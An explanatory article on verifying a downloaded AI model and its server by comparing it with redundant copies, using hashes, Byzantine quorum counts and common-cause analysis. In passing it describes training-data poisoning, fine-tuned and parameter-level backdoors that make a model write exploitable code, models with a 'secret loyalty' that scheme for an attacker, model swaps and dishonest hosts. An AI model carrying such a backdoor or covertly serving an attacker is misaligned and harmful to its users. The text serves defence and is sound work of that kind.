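# Checking a New AI Component Against Redundant Copies: How Many Are Needed and How Closely They Must Agree

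## What is being checked, and against what

Checking by comparison is a way to find out whether an AI model, or a machine that runs one, has been tampered with or damaged. Before relying on a new component, an organisation compares it with other instances of the same model, or with other models that do the same work, and looks for differences. Engineers have long built flight-control computers and databases this way, with several machines doing one job so that a disagreement exposes a fault. Comparison is especially useful for AI models because direct inspection works so badly. An engineer can take an ordinary program apart and map what it does, but a language model is far less transparent, even to someone who has the complete file, as Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* points out.

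A team has downloaded an open-weight language model, one that its developer lets anyone download, and wants to run it on a new server. The component is whatever the team adds and checks. Here it is the model file and the server that will run it, but in other cases it could be a separately trained model. The team can also consult n copies, not counting the new component, where n is here between three and seven. A copy is another instance of what should be the same model, held or run by someone else, such as a university laboratory, a sister company or a commercial host. The team assumes that at most f of the copies are compromised, where f is here one or two, but does not know which ones.

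A copy is compromised if an attacker controls it, or if it has changed in a way its owner did not intend, including by accident, such as when a disk fails. Attackers cause more trouble because they can make a copy give any answer, or behave perfectly for as long as a test lasts. If the team announces its own result first, an attacker can have the copy repeat it, so the team should collect the other answers before revealing its own.

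### Weights, inference and hashes

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines them as the parameters that represent the strength of the connections between the nodes of a neural network. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly, using examples, and afterwards they play a large part in determining the model's output for a given input. If the team's model has 27 billion weights at 16 bits each, they take up 54 gigabytes. The much larger Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, and would fill 5.6 terabytes at the same precision.

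Weights can't be run on their own. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) counts a model as open-weight only if the developer also supplies the tokenizer (which cuts text into the word fragments, or tokens, that the model operates on), a full description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. The team has therefore received a package of files, any of which could be the faulty one.

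Inference means running the model. The server turns the user's text into tokens, passes them through the weights layer by layer, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. It draws one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most likely token. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes the weights, which usually stay fixed after deployment, from the activations, which are intermediate results that last only as long as the calculation. Comparing copies depends on the weights staying fixed. An intact copy holds the same 27 billion numbers today as last month, so any difference between two files has a cause that someone can look for.

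A cryptographic hash function lets an organisation compare its 54-gigabyte file with the copies held by seven partners without sending the file to them. The function computes a short string, called a hash, from a file of any length. The widely used function SHA-256 produces a hash of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, while changing a single bit gives a completely different one. The function's design also makes it infeasible to construct a second file with the same hash, and the chance that two different files share one by accident is about 1 in 10^77. Two organisations can therefore establish that they hold the same file by comparing 64 characters, for example over the telephone.

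### Where corruption gets in

In *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Banerjee and Aarne (2026) define the integrity of an AI system as freedom from secret or unauthorized modifications that could compromise its outputs or behaviour. They divide attacks on integrity into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes the model less intelligent, less reliable or more expensive to run. Subversion plants behaviour that serves the attacker. This can be a steady political slant, a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger), or what they call a secret loyalty, where the model schemes on the attacker's behalf in many situations without needing a trigger.

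The division matters because the two kinds of attack look different in a comparison. A sabotaged model does worse at ordinary work, so ordinary test inputs have a fair chance of exposing it. Banerjee, in a shorter essay on the same subject, concedes that some attacks could hurt real use without lowering benchmark scores. A steady slant also shows up on ordinary questions. A backdoored model, however, can answer nearly every question correctly. Accidental damage is easier to find because it mostly resembles sabotage.

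The earliest way to compromise a model is to add poisoned examples to its training data. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In July 2026, Digital Trends reported that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, had poisoned an open-weight model with only ten examples, for under $100 and in about an hour. The model then wrote code with a flaw that lets attackers run commands on someone else's machine.

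These two experiments pose different problems for the team. If a model is poisoned before the developer publishes it, every faithful copy contains the poison, so the copies all agree. Paxton-Fear fine-tuned a model that was already public, which means she trained the finished model a little further. Her version has different weights from the developer's, so comparing the files would expose it.

**Storage and transfer.** The package can be altered or replaced between the end of training and its arrival on the team's disk. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), notes that an insider could alter a model after training and before publication. After publication, outsiders can pass off a malicious package as the real one. In spring 2026, a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter posed as OpenAI's release of its Privacy Filter model and copied the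 description almost word for word. It reached the top of the trending list on Hugging Face, the main public hub for AI models, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026). The attackers may have inflated that count to make the repository look trustworthy. A loader script packaged with the model delivered the malware, so hashing only the weights would not have detected it.

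The hub itself can also be compromised. In July 2026 an intruder got into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure and harvested cloud and cluster credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models. If the intruder had altered one, everyone who downloaded it afterwards would have received the same altered file. An attacker can also replace the weights with a poisoned set after the model is in service, which a single check on the day of delivery would miss. Banerjee and Aarne call this a model swap attack. Their defence is to check hashes at each stage of development, and Banerjee adds regular checks against a reference hash during deployment.

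Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing only about 0.02% of a model's parameters, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). In a model with 27 billion weights, that would be about 5.4 million. A hash detects a change this small as reliably as it detects the replacement of half the file.

**Serving.** A perfect file still gives bad answers if the server mishandles it. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes how Moonshot learned this from its own open models. After users reported odd benchmark scores, the company traced a significant portion of them to wrong sampling settings. It enforced the right settings on its own service, but then found a large gap between a third party's results and its own. Tests of other hosts showed that such gaps were widespread. Moonshot now publishes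 tests for particular faults, including bugs in the cache where a server keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens.

Precision is another source of trouble. Hosts save money by quantization, which means storing each weight in fewer bits; at 4 bits the team's model shrinks from 54 gigabytes to about 13.5. Ferrara (2026) observes in *The model you audit is not the model you ship* that developers evaluate the full-precision model, but the public uses the compressed one, and hardly anyone repeats the evaluation. In *Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer*, the newsletter collectgarbage compared hosts of GLM 5.2, a model released at 8 bits. The 4-bit versions used 6% more tokens per problem, and their outputs were statistically distinguishable from the original's. DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose developer had trained it for 4 bits, held up much better. So 4-bit precision alone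 doesn't prove corruption; it matters whether the developer trained and tested the model for that precision.

A host may also run a different model altogether. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited 24 endpoints (addresses where a service answers requests) belonging to resellers who advertise well-known models. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which infers a model's identity from its answers to chosen questions, and three more deviated substantially from the official version. On MedQA, a benchmark of medical questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a difference in behaviour does not identify its cause, and that even a fingerprint matching another model is evidence of substitution but not proof. These were unofficial resellers, so their failure rate is weak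 evidence about reputable hosts. But reputable hosts have also served models that deviate from the original. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit by Gao and colleagues in which a third of the endpoints offering Meta's Llama models deviated from the reference weights.

A host can also substitute another model only some of the time. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a dishonest host that sends each request to a cheaper model with some fixed probability. If that probability is 5%, a team that tries 20 prompts has a 36% chance (0.95 to the power 20) of getting the genuine model every time.

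### Three comparisons

The easiest check is whether the files have the **same bytes**. The team hashes every file in the package and compares the results with the hashes that the copies' holders report. If all of them match, the team has the same files, bit for bit, as whoever computed those hashes. The match doesn't show what the server runs, since it may load the file wrongly or load another one. According to CoSAI, a match with a hash that the developer has signed guarantees that nobody has altered the model since the signing, but not that the model is accurate, fair or robust. A mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that a holder has done something wrong, because converting the same weights to another file format or compressing them to 4 bits also changes the bytes.

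**Same computation.** To check the server, the team sends the same input to the component and the copies and compares the outputs, either the text or the probabilities behind it. A match shows that the weights, precision, code and settings together produced the same result on that input, but other inputs remain untested. The match is usually approximate, because numerical noise makes honest servers differ slightly and honest operators choose different settings. *API-TAIL* therefore requires its own test to flag any honest host no more than 10% of the time.

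Comparing bytes first makes sense wherever the files are available. Microsoft and NVIDIA explain why in guidance quoted by Help Net Security: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves."

Neither of these checks can reveal poisoning that happened before publication, because every faithful copy contains it. The team can still give the same task to the component and a separately trained model, preferably one from another developer trained on other data. Two sound models will word their answers differently and sometimes disagree on substance, so a mismatch is only a reason to look closer. A match shows only that the two models reached the same answer to one question. This is weak evidence, but it comes from a model that is not a copy. If the attacker reached only one of the two training runs, the other model will not normally reproduce the planted behaviour,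 so the two will answer differently on any input that triggers it.

The table shows what the team would see in each case if the copies hold the model exactly as the developer published it and run it correctly.

| Corruption in the component | Same bytes | Same computation | Different model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoned training data, before publication | No difference | No difference | A difference, if the input sets off the planted behaviour |
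| File changed in storage or transfer | A difference, always | A difference, if the test inputs bring it out | Hard to tell from ordinary disagreement, unless large |
| Wrong precision, faulty code or substituted model in serving | No difference, if the file on disk is intact | A difference, if it exceeds the noise on the inputs sent | Hard to tell from ordinary disagreement, unless large |

Unless enough of the copies are sound, agreement shows only that the component matches them, not that it is sound. Suppose the team consults three copies, but an attacker has replaced two of them with an altered file and put the same file on the site from which the team downloaded its component. The component then matches two of the three copies, and the third copy is the only good file of the four. A team that went by majority vote would install the altered model and report the laboratory with the good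 copy as faulty. More copies would help, and the number needed depends on f.

More copies would not help against poisoned training data, because every copy then counts as compromised (f = n) and all the hashes still match.

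## How many copies are needed if some may be compromised

The number of copies depends on who has to decide and on whether anyone can prove that a copy is lying. To keep the counting simple, assume that agreement is exact: every sound copy holds the developer's 54-gigabyte file and reports the same hash. A compromised copy can report any hash or none at all, and the compromised copies can coordinate their answers. If there are at most f of them, the minimum numbers are:

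| Who decides | Minimum | f = 1 | f = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One verifier, if anyone can check the evidence for an answer | f + 1 | 2 | 3 |
| One verifier that hears every copy directly | 2f + 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Several participants that must decide alike, with signed messages | 2f + 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Several participants that must decide alike, without signatures | 3f + 1 | 4 | 7 |

### One team that hears every copy

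The team asks each of the n holders for a hash. If f + 1 of them report the same hash, the team can trust it without knowing which holder was honest, because at most f copies are compromised and at least one of the matching hashes must come from a sound copy. Fewer matching reports aren't enough, because f compromised copies can all produce the same false hash. The threshold k must therefore be at least f + 1. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, use this rule in a system that runs one service on several servers, where a client accepts a result once f + 1 servers have returned it.

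The team must also be sure of receiving f + 1 matching reports. Compromised copies may lie or stay silent, so the team can count on only n − f correct answers. It therefore needs n − f ≥ f + 1, or at least 2f + 1 copies. If f = 1 and the team has only two copies, they may report different hashes, leaving it no reason to prefer either. With a third copy, two matching correct answers will eventually arrive, so the team can identify the right hash without setting a deadline for slow holders.

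Even f + 1 copies are useful, because if they all agree, at least one of them is sound and their hash is right. A team with two copies and f = 1 will therefore never trust a false hash, but one compromised holder can stop it from trusting any hash. Adding another f copies guarantees that the team will get an answer.

With more copies than the minimum, the team can choose the threshold k. With seven copies and k = 3, three compromised copies can pass a corrupted component, but five would have to report a wrong hash or none before the team refused a sound one. At k = 5, it takes five compromised copies to pass a corrupted component and three to block a sound one. At k = 4, either error takes four. If the threshold is low, two different hashes can both reach it. For example, if three copies report one hash and four report another, at least three are compromised, so a team that assumed f = 2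 knows that its assumption was too low.

Usually there is no such warning. Li and Mazières point out in *Beyond One-third Faulty Replicas in Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems* that traditional protocols guarantee nothing once more than f replicas are faulty, and that malicious replicas can then make clients accept arbitrary results. This applied to the team that lost two of its three copies to an attacker, since three copies are enough only for f = 1. The team needed five copies to tolerate two compromised ones.

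### Why the component has no vote

Counting the component as one of the copies can lead the team to install an altered model. Suppose the team assumes that at most one copy is compromised (f = 1) and has two copies, so the component provides a third vote. If an attacker has altered the component and one of the copies in the same way, two of the three hashes match and the team installs the altered model, even though only one copy was compromised, as the team had assumed.

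Up to f copies may be compromised, and the component may be compromised as well. If the component votes, up to f + 1 of the n + 1 votes can be bad. For the sound votes to outnumber them, n + 1 must be at least 2(f + 1) + 1, so the team needs at least 2f + 2 copies. If the component has no vote, 2f + 1 copies are enough. With three copies and no vote for the component, the attack fails because two sound copies report the right hash and the component doesn't match it.

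The team should work out the correct hash from the copies alone before looking at the component's hash. If it instead assumed that at most f of all n + 1 files, including the component, are bad, two copies would be enough for f = 1. But it would then be assuming, without grounds, that an attacker who reached the component reached neither copy.

### When one sound copy is enough

Suppose the developer has signed the hash of the release, and the team has the developer's public key from a source it trusts. A holder with a sound file can send the hash with its signature, and the team can check the signature without trusting the holder. A false hash won't have a valid signature, so the team ignores it, and a compromised holder can do no more harm by lying than by not answering. The team therefore needs only one sound copy to answer, which means n − f ≥ 1, so the minimum is n = f + 1. The same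 number is needed when machines can crash but never lie.

Old releases also carry valid signatures, so a compromised holder could offer an outdated one. The team should take the newest signed release that anyone offers, since at least one of the f + 1 holders will offer the current one. Other evidence can replace a signature, such as a disputed calculation step short enough for a referee to redo.

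### How a server joins a replicated system

A server joining a group of replicas faces the same problem as the new component. It has to establish that its data match the other replicas' data, although some of those replicas may report false data. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (Castro and Liskov, 2002) gives a procedure for a replica that has fallen behind or is recovering from a possible compromise. A new server could follow the same steps, starting from an empty disk.

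Each replica arranges its data as a tree, with small pages at the bottom and partitions above them. Each partition has a digest (a hash) that depends on the digests of its parts, so the root digest covers all the data. The joining server requests the root digest from the other replicas and waits until f + 1 of them have sent the same one. It then queries a single replica for the digests one level down and checks that they combine to give the root digest. If they don't, it queries another replica. Where a digest differs from its own, the server goes down another level, until it finds which of its pages are wrong and fetches correct copies.

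So the server needs agreement from f + 1 replicas only for the root. After that, one replica, even an untrusted one, can supply all the data, because the server can check each piece against a digest it already has.

In their experiments, Castro and Liskov used a four-level tree with 256 parts per partition and 4-kilobyte pages. Such a tree can hold 256³ pages, or about 69 gigabytes, so the team's model would fit. If one weight were wrong, the server would fetch three sets of 256 digests and one page. With SHA-256, that is less than 30 kilobytes, compared with 54 gigabytes to download the model again.

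The service runs on 3f + 1 replicas to tolerate f compromised ones, although f + 1 matching reports are enough to confirm a digest. It needs the other replicas because the data change while it is running. Suppose there were only three replicas, A, B and C, with f = 1. The service stores version 2 of a file on A and B without waiting for C, which might be faulty and never reply. Later a client gets replies only from B and C. B is compromised and reports version 1. C is sound but missed the update, so it also reports version 1. The client now has f + 1 matching reports, but they are out of date.

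With four replicas, one of which may be faulty, each update reaches at least three and each client gets replies from at least three. These two groups share at least two replicas, so at least one shared replica is not faulty and has the new version. In general, if up to f of n replicas may be faulty, the groups share at least n − 2f. Up to f of those may be faulty, so n − 3f must be at least 1, which means at least 3f + 1 replicas are needed.

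A published weight file doesn't change, so 2f + 1 copies are still enough to check it. But the team should ask each holder for the hash of a named release, because even honest holders may give different answers if asked what they are running now.

### Several parties that must decide alike

Now suppose the decision is made by three offices, A, B and C, instead of one team. Each runs a server, and either all three must switch to the new component or none may. Each office tests the component on its own questions and votes, and the majority decides. A and B vote honestly, A to accept and B to reject. C is compromised, and tells A that it votes to accept but tells B that it votes to reject. A counts two votes in favour and installs the component, while B counts two against and keeps the old model.

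C has a Byzantine fault, which means it may do anything, including telling different parties different things. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals camped around an enemy city have to agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. The same researchers had already solved the problem in plainer terms in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980). The problem arose in the design of SIFT, a fault-tolerant computer for controlling aircraft, whose designers had "naively assumed" that simple majority votes would be enough. Before the 1980 paper, engineers generally believed that three processors could tolerate a fault in one of them.

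A and B can compare the votes they received from C, but this doesn't make their tallies match. A received a vote to accept from C, while B reports that C voted to reject. Either C is compromised and sent two different votes, or B is compromised and made up its report. A can't tell which. If B is compromised, C is sound, and A must count the vote C actually cast, which is to accept. Since the two cases look the same to A, it must count "accept" in both. By the same reasoning, B must count "reject".

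Pease and colleagues prove that the problem remains even with infinitely many rounds of messages. They extend the proof to any number of participants up to 3f by dividing them into three groups of at most f and having each group act as one office.

A fourth office, D, makes agreement possible. In the first round, every office sends its vote to the other three, and in the second, it passes on the votes it has received. A then has three reports of C's vote, one directly from C, one through B and one through D. A counts the vote that at least two reports agree on, or a default if no two agree.

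- If C is compromised, A, B and D are all sound and pass on exactly what they heard. All three work from the same three reports and count the same vote for C, even if C told each of them something different.
- If C is sound, at most one of the two relayed reports can be false. The direct report and the honest relay outvote it.

To tolerate two compromised participants (f = 2), the procedure needs seven participants and three rounds. In the version by Lamport and colleagues, settling one participant's vote takes 9 messages with four participants and 156 with seven. The extra traffic hardly matters for votes or hashes of a few dozen bytes.

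The offices needed 3f + 1 because the honest ones disagreed at the start, so C could lead each one to a different result. Checking the hash of a published file is easier because every sound copy gives the same answer. However many teams asked the same 2f + 1 copies directly, each team would get the right hash at least f + 1 times and any false one at most f times, so they would all reach the same conclusion. An organisation that only checks files will therefore rarely need 3f + 1.

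Suppose every office signs its votes, so that nobody can alter or invent another office's vote. A and B now send each other the signed votes they received from C. Each then holds two contradictory votes signed by C, so both know that C is compromised, discard its vote and apply a default. Three offices are now enough to reach the same decision with f = 1.

Pease and colleagues show that with signatures the procedure works for any number of participants, however many are faulty. A summary of their paper on Microsoft's website, however, puts the requirement at 2f + 1 participants, where f is the number compromised. The two are compatible because signatures ensure that all the sound participants end up with the same list of votes, but a compromised participant can still sign a bad vote and send it to everyone. The majority on the list is trustworthy only if sound votes outnumber compromised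 ones, which takes at least 2f + 1 participants.

The developer's signature reduces the number of copies needed to f + 1, because a compromised holder can't produce one for an altered file. Signatures from the holders don't reduce the number when a single team receives every holder's hash directly, because a compromised holder can sign a false hash. They do record who reported what, which is useful if a holder later denies a report.

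### Does voting among AI models take 3f + 1?

*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) applies the same arithmetic to AI systems in operation. It proposes replacing a single model with 3f + 1 modules in order to tolerate f faulty ones. Each module receives the same input and proposes an answer or an action, and the system acts only on a proposal that enough modules support. Tolerating one faulty module therefore takes four modules and up to four times the computation. The modules can be copies of one model, but the paper favours using different models because they are less likely to make the same mistake. It argues from principles and examples and reports no experiments.

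It doesn't specify whether "a dedicated voter component" counts the votes or the modules exchange messages and vote among themselves. If the modules vote among themselves, a compromised module can send different messages to different modules, and without signatures 3f + 1 modules are needed. But a trusted voter that receives every module's answer directly is in the same position as the team with its hashes. It can act on f + 1 matching answers, and 2f + 1 modules are enough to guarantee them if sound modules give the same answer. Tolerating one fault then takes three modules instead of four, which saves a quarter of the computation, and tolerating two takes five instead of seven, which saves about 29%.

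The paper itself contains most of this argument. deVadoss and Artzt note that a decision module can rely on f + 1 matching responses, and their example of an AI assistant compares the answers of three instances. The 3f + 1 rule comes from systems without a trusted central party, and the proposal applies it to both designs.

The smaller number is enough only if all the modules work from the same input and the voter is sound. Lamport and colleagues warn that majority voting is reliable only when the inputs match, and that a faulty input device can send different values to different processors. A trusted voter can prevent this by sending every module the same input. But a compromised voter can approve anything, and deVadoss and Artzt raise the same objection to relying on a single monitor. Still, a program that compares a few short answers is tiny compared with a language model, and engineers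 can inspect all of it.

An organisation that trusts no single voter can still run fewer than 3f + 1 models. *Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services* (Yin, Martin and colleagues) divides the work between machines that agree on the order of requests and machines that carry them out. Only 2f + 1 machines are needed to carry out the requests if up to f of them may be faulty. Ordering the requests still takes 3f + 1 machines, but these don't have to load the model. For f = 1, an organisation would run three expensive model servers and four cheap machines instead of four expensive servers.

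When the modules do vote among themselves, the number that must agree also matters. deVadoss and Artzt consider five modules with f = 1 and suggest acting once three or four agree. Three is too few because two groups of three out of five can have only one module in common, and if that module is compromised, it can support one action in the first group and a different one in the second. Two groups of four share at least three modules, at least two of which are uncompromised.

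All these counts assume that sound modules give identical answers, but separately trained language models rarely do. The proposal suggests reducing each answer to something comparable, such as a label or one action from a fixed list. If answers agree only approximately, the number of copies needed has to be recalculated.

### From a fixed f to a probability

The team doesn't know f in advance and may find it easier to estimate how likely each copy is to be compromised. Suppose the chance is 10% for each copy, independently of the others. With three copies, the probability that a majority (two or three) is compromised is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. The table shows the same calculation for five and seven copies, and for a chance of 5%.

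| Copies | Compromised copies that make a majority | Chance of a compromised majority, at 10% per copy | At 5% per copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 2.8% | 0.73% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.86% | 0.12% |
| 7 | 4 | 0.27% | 0.02% |

If each copy has a 10% chance of being compromised, each additional pair of copies cuts the risk to about a third of what it was. Halving that chance reduces the risk slightly more than going from three copies to five, and may well be cheaper. If each copy has a 50% chance of being compromised, adding more doesn't change the risk.

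Regular checks can lower the chance that more than f copies are compromised at once. Castro and Liskov's system restarts and checks every copy on a schedule, even if no one suspects a problem. An attacker then has to compromise more than f copies within a short period, which can be a few minutes, instead of one by one over years.

For hashes, the percentages in the table overstate the danger if the attackers don't coordinate. A compromised majority leads to a false acceptance only if enough of its members report the same false hash and the component has that hash too. Suppose two unrelated attackers have each altered one of three copies. The team receives three different hashes and accepts nothing. It loses some time and has to look for more copies, but it hasn't installed a corrupted model. Accidental damage is also unlikely to cause a false acceptance, since two disks that fail separately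 will practically never produce the same file.

Suppose whoever altered the component controls half of the compromised copies, and unrelated attackers or faulty disks account for the other half. Each copy then has a 5% chance of returning the component's false hash. The last column of the table gives the resulting probability of a false acceptance, which for three copies is 0.73% instead of 2.8%.

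This protection depends on having many possible answers. The team should ask each holder for the hash itself, because two holders lying independently will not give the same wrong hash. If the team asks only whether the holder's file matches the team's, both can falsely say yes. AI modules that choose from a short list of actions have less of this protection, because two faulty modules can easily pick the same wrong action by chance.

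The table understates the danger if the copies are not independent. If one password opens all seven copies and has a 10% chance of being stolen, the chance of a compromised majority is at least 10%, and the four extra copies do not protect against that theft.

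## Whether the copies can fail together

A common cause is one event or shared origin that corrupts several copies at once, such as a stolen password that opens every copy. Suppose each copy still has a 10% chance of being compromised independently, but there is also a 2% chance that a single event corrupts them all, such as tampering with the upload from which every holder took the file. With seven copies, the chance of a compromised majority is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0027, or about 2.3%, compared with 0.27% without the common cause.

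| Copies | No common cause | 2% common cause | 1% common cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2.8% | 4.7% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| 7 | 0.27% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| 15 | 0.003% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

If a single event has a 2% chance of corrupting every copy, adding more copies can't bring the risk below 2%, because the event would corrupt those too. Making the event less likely does lower the risk, and five copies with a 1% chance of such an event are safer than any number of copies with a 2% chance.

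A common cause also removes much of the protection of hashes, because seven holders who downloaded the same altered file will all report the same false hash. Suppose the component came from that file too, and that, as before, only half of the independent compromises return its false hash. The chance of a false acceptance with seven copies is then 2.02%, and the common cause accounts for 99% of it.

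A shared cause can raise the risk of a corrupted majority even if it affects fewer than half of the copies. Suppose an event with a 2% chance corrupts three of the seven copies. An attacker then needs only one of the other four for a majority, and the chance that at least one of them is compromised is 34%. The total risk of a corrupted majority is about 1%, more than three times what it would be without the event.

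### Counting causes instead of copies

He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, propose counting the causes behind a vote. They are concerned with AI agents that vote on whether to carry out an action, such as deleting a spare copy of a database. If all the agents consult the same monitoring service, and it wrongly reports that nobody is using the database, then five approvals rest on one mistake. The team can apply the same method to its copies:

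1. For each copy, list the upload it came from, the base model, the training data, the serving software and the operator. Trace each entry back a step, since two uploads may come from one account and two operators may rent machines from one cloud company.
2. Beside each entry, note every copy that it could corrupt. Also give each copy a cause of its own, such as a stolen password that opens only that copy.
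3. Find the fewest causes that together reach k copies, where k is the number that must agree with the component before the team accepts it.

He and Yu call this number the structural epistemic cut, or cut for short. If the cut is 1, a single event can make the team accept a corrupted component. Here is such a list for seven copies of the team's model:

| Copy | Upload source | Serving software | Operator |
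| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Public hub | Engine X | Host A |
| 2 | Public hub | Engine X | Host A |
| 3 | Public hub | Engine Y | Host B |
| 4 | Public hub | Engine Y | Host C |
| 5 | Public hub | Engine Y | Host D |
| 6 | Disk from the developer | Engine X | University laboratory |
| 7 | Developer's own site | Engine X | Sister company |

The table leaves out the base model and the training data because they are the same for all seven copies. Counting them would make the cut 1, since poisoned training data would corrupt every copy. Only a separately trained model can help with that, so the team excludes this cause from the cut it calculates, along with tampering at the developer before release. He and Yu likewise define the cut relative to a declared list of causes.

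The serving software doesn't affect hashes, so the team can ignore that column too for a hash check. With k = 3 the cut is still 1, because the hub's upload reaches five copies. Raising k to 6 would raise the cut to 2, but then any two holders could block a sound component by staying silent. A better option is to ignore four of the five mirrors. With the remaining three copies and k = 2, an attacker needs two separate causes, and one silent holder can't block the check.

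Adding copies without changing k never raises the cut. He and Yu prove this by noting that any group that could decide before still can. If no cause reaches more than r copies, the cut is at least k/r, rounded up, and at most k. These bounds give the team a quick estimate before it works through the combinations.

The team often won't know whether two copies share a cause. In that case, He and Yu would assume they do. A shared cause can only lower the cut or leave it unchanged, so this assumption can't make the copies look more independent than they are.

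He and Yu have tested the method only in simulation. They fed false evidence to groups of three simulated reviewers, in which an action needed two approvals. When all three reviewers relied on the same corrupted source, groups of copies of one model approved unsafe actions 97.3% of the time, and groups of three different models did so 96.8% of the time. When each reviewer had its own source and only one source was corrupted, groups of copies approved unsafe actions 6.7% of the time. He and Yu set the reviewers' error rates themselves, so these results illustrate the argument but are not evidence about real models. They have also written 120 tasks for testing real models but report no results from them.

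### Listing what may fail together

Fault-tolerance researchers had an exact way to describe shared failures long before voting was used with AI agents. *Byzantine Quorum Systems*, by Malkhi and Reiter, replaces the usual assumption that at most f servers are compromised with a list of sets of servers, called a fail-prone system. At least one set on the list is assumed to always contain all the compromised servers. The usual assumption is the special case in which the list holds every set of f servers. Malkhi and Reiter wanted a more general assumption because break-ins may not be independent. An attacker who can enter one server may also be able to enter others in the same building, under the same administrators, or with the same hardware and software.

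With such a list, the team trusts a hash if the holders who report it don't all belong to any single listed set, because at least one of them must then be sound. This test replaces the requirement that f + 1 holders report the same hash.

The team can count on finding such a hash if no two listed sets together cover all the copies. Suppose the compromised copies all lie in one listed set, so every copy outside it is sound and reports the right hash. If those sound copies all belonged to a second listed set, the two sets would cover all the copies, and the team couldn't tell which set contained the compromised ones. If every listed set has f members, n must be greater than 2f, so the minimum is the familiar 2f + 1.

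For the hash check, the seven copies in the table fall into three sets. Copies 1 to 5 form one set because they depend on the hub's upload, and copies 6 and 7 each form a set of their own. Host A's two copies are both in the first set, so they don't need a separate one. No two of the three sets cover all seven copies, so the condition holds. The team trusts a hash once holders from two different sets report it. If someone has altered the hub's upload, all five mirrors report a false hash, but the laboratory and the sister company outweigh them because the mirrors count as only one source.

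The five mirrors therefore count as one copy. Malkhi and Reiter similarly treat each cluster of servers as a "super-element". The team has three sources, so by the 2f + 1 rule it can tolerate the failure of any one of them. To tolerate two failures it would need five sources, and the two it adds could not be more mirrors, because they must not depend on any of the existing sources.

Now suppose the laboratory and the sister company keep their files with the same cloud company, whose administrators could alter both. Copies 6 and 7 can then fail together, as the five mirrors can, and these two sets include every copy. If the mirrors report one hash and copies 6 and 7 report another, either set could be wrong, and the larger number of mirrors is no reason to prefer them.

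The serving software matters again when the team compares outputs. Suppose for now that sound copies give identical outputs and that no cloud company links copies 6 and 7. Engine X runs copies 1, 2, 6 and 7, so that set and the hub's set cover all seven copies. The team can fix this by asking the laboratory to use a third engine. Moving the laboratory to engine Y wouldn't work, because X and Y together would then run all the copies.

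Data that change while the system is running need stricter conditions. *Asymmetric Distributed Trust* (2019) requires, for Byzantine quorum systems, that no three listed sets together cover all the servers, which corresponds to n > 3f. Malkhi and Reiter require that no four sets do so, or n > 4f, when clients store unsigned data. Without signatures, a reader couldn't distinguish the sound, up-to-date servers it reaches from servers returning false data if the sound ones all fit into one listed set. For a published weight file, the two-set condition is enough.

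### Programs that different people wrote

Someone could discover every dependency in the team's table by asking. But programs can also fail together even when the people who wrote them never met. Engineers have studied this since 1978, when researchers first proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system runs all the versions and follows the majority. They hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that the method was mostly confined to safety-critical systems because N versions cost about N times as much as one.

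Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave one specification to students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine, and told them not to discuss it with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each of the 27 programs first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program already run on several million tests. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 output values was wrong.

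The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on some inputs eight programs failed together, which would practically never happen in a million tests if failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. They had suspected this result because people tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem even when they work alone. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had been hardest.

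Defenders of N-version programming replied that a stricter development process would prevent shared errors, and cited their own experiments. Still, the students' programs were good enough to pass a realistic acceptance test. Knight and Leveson concluded that anyone who estimates the benefit of redundancy must allow for shared errors, not that redundancy was useless.

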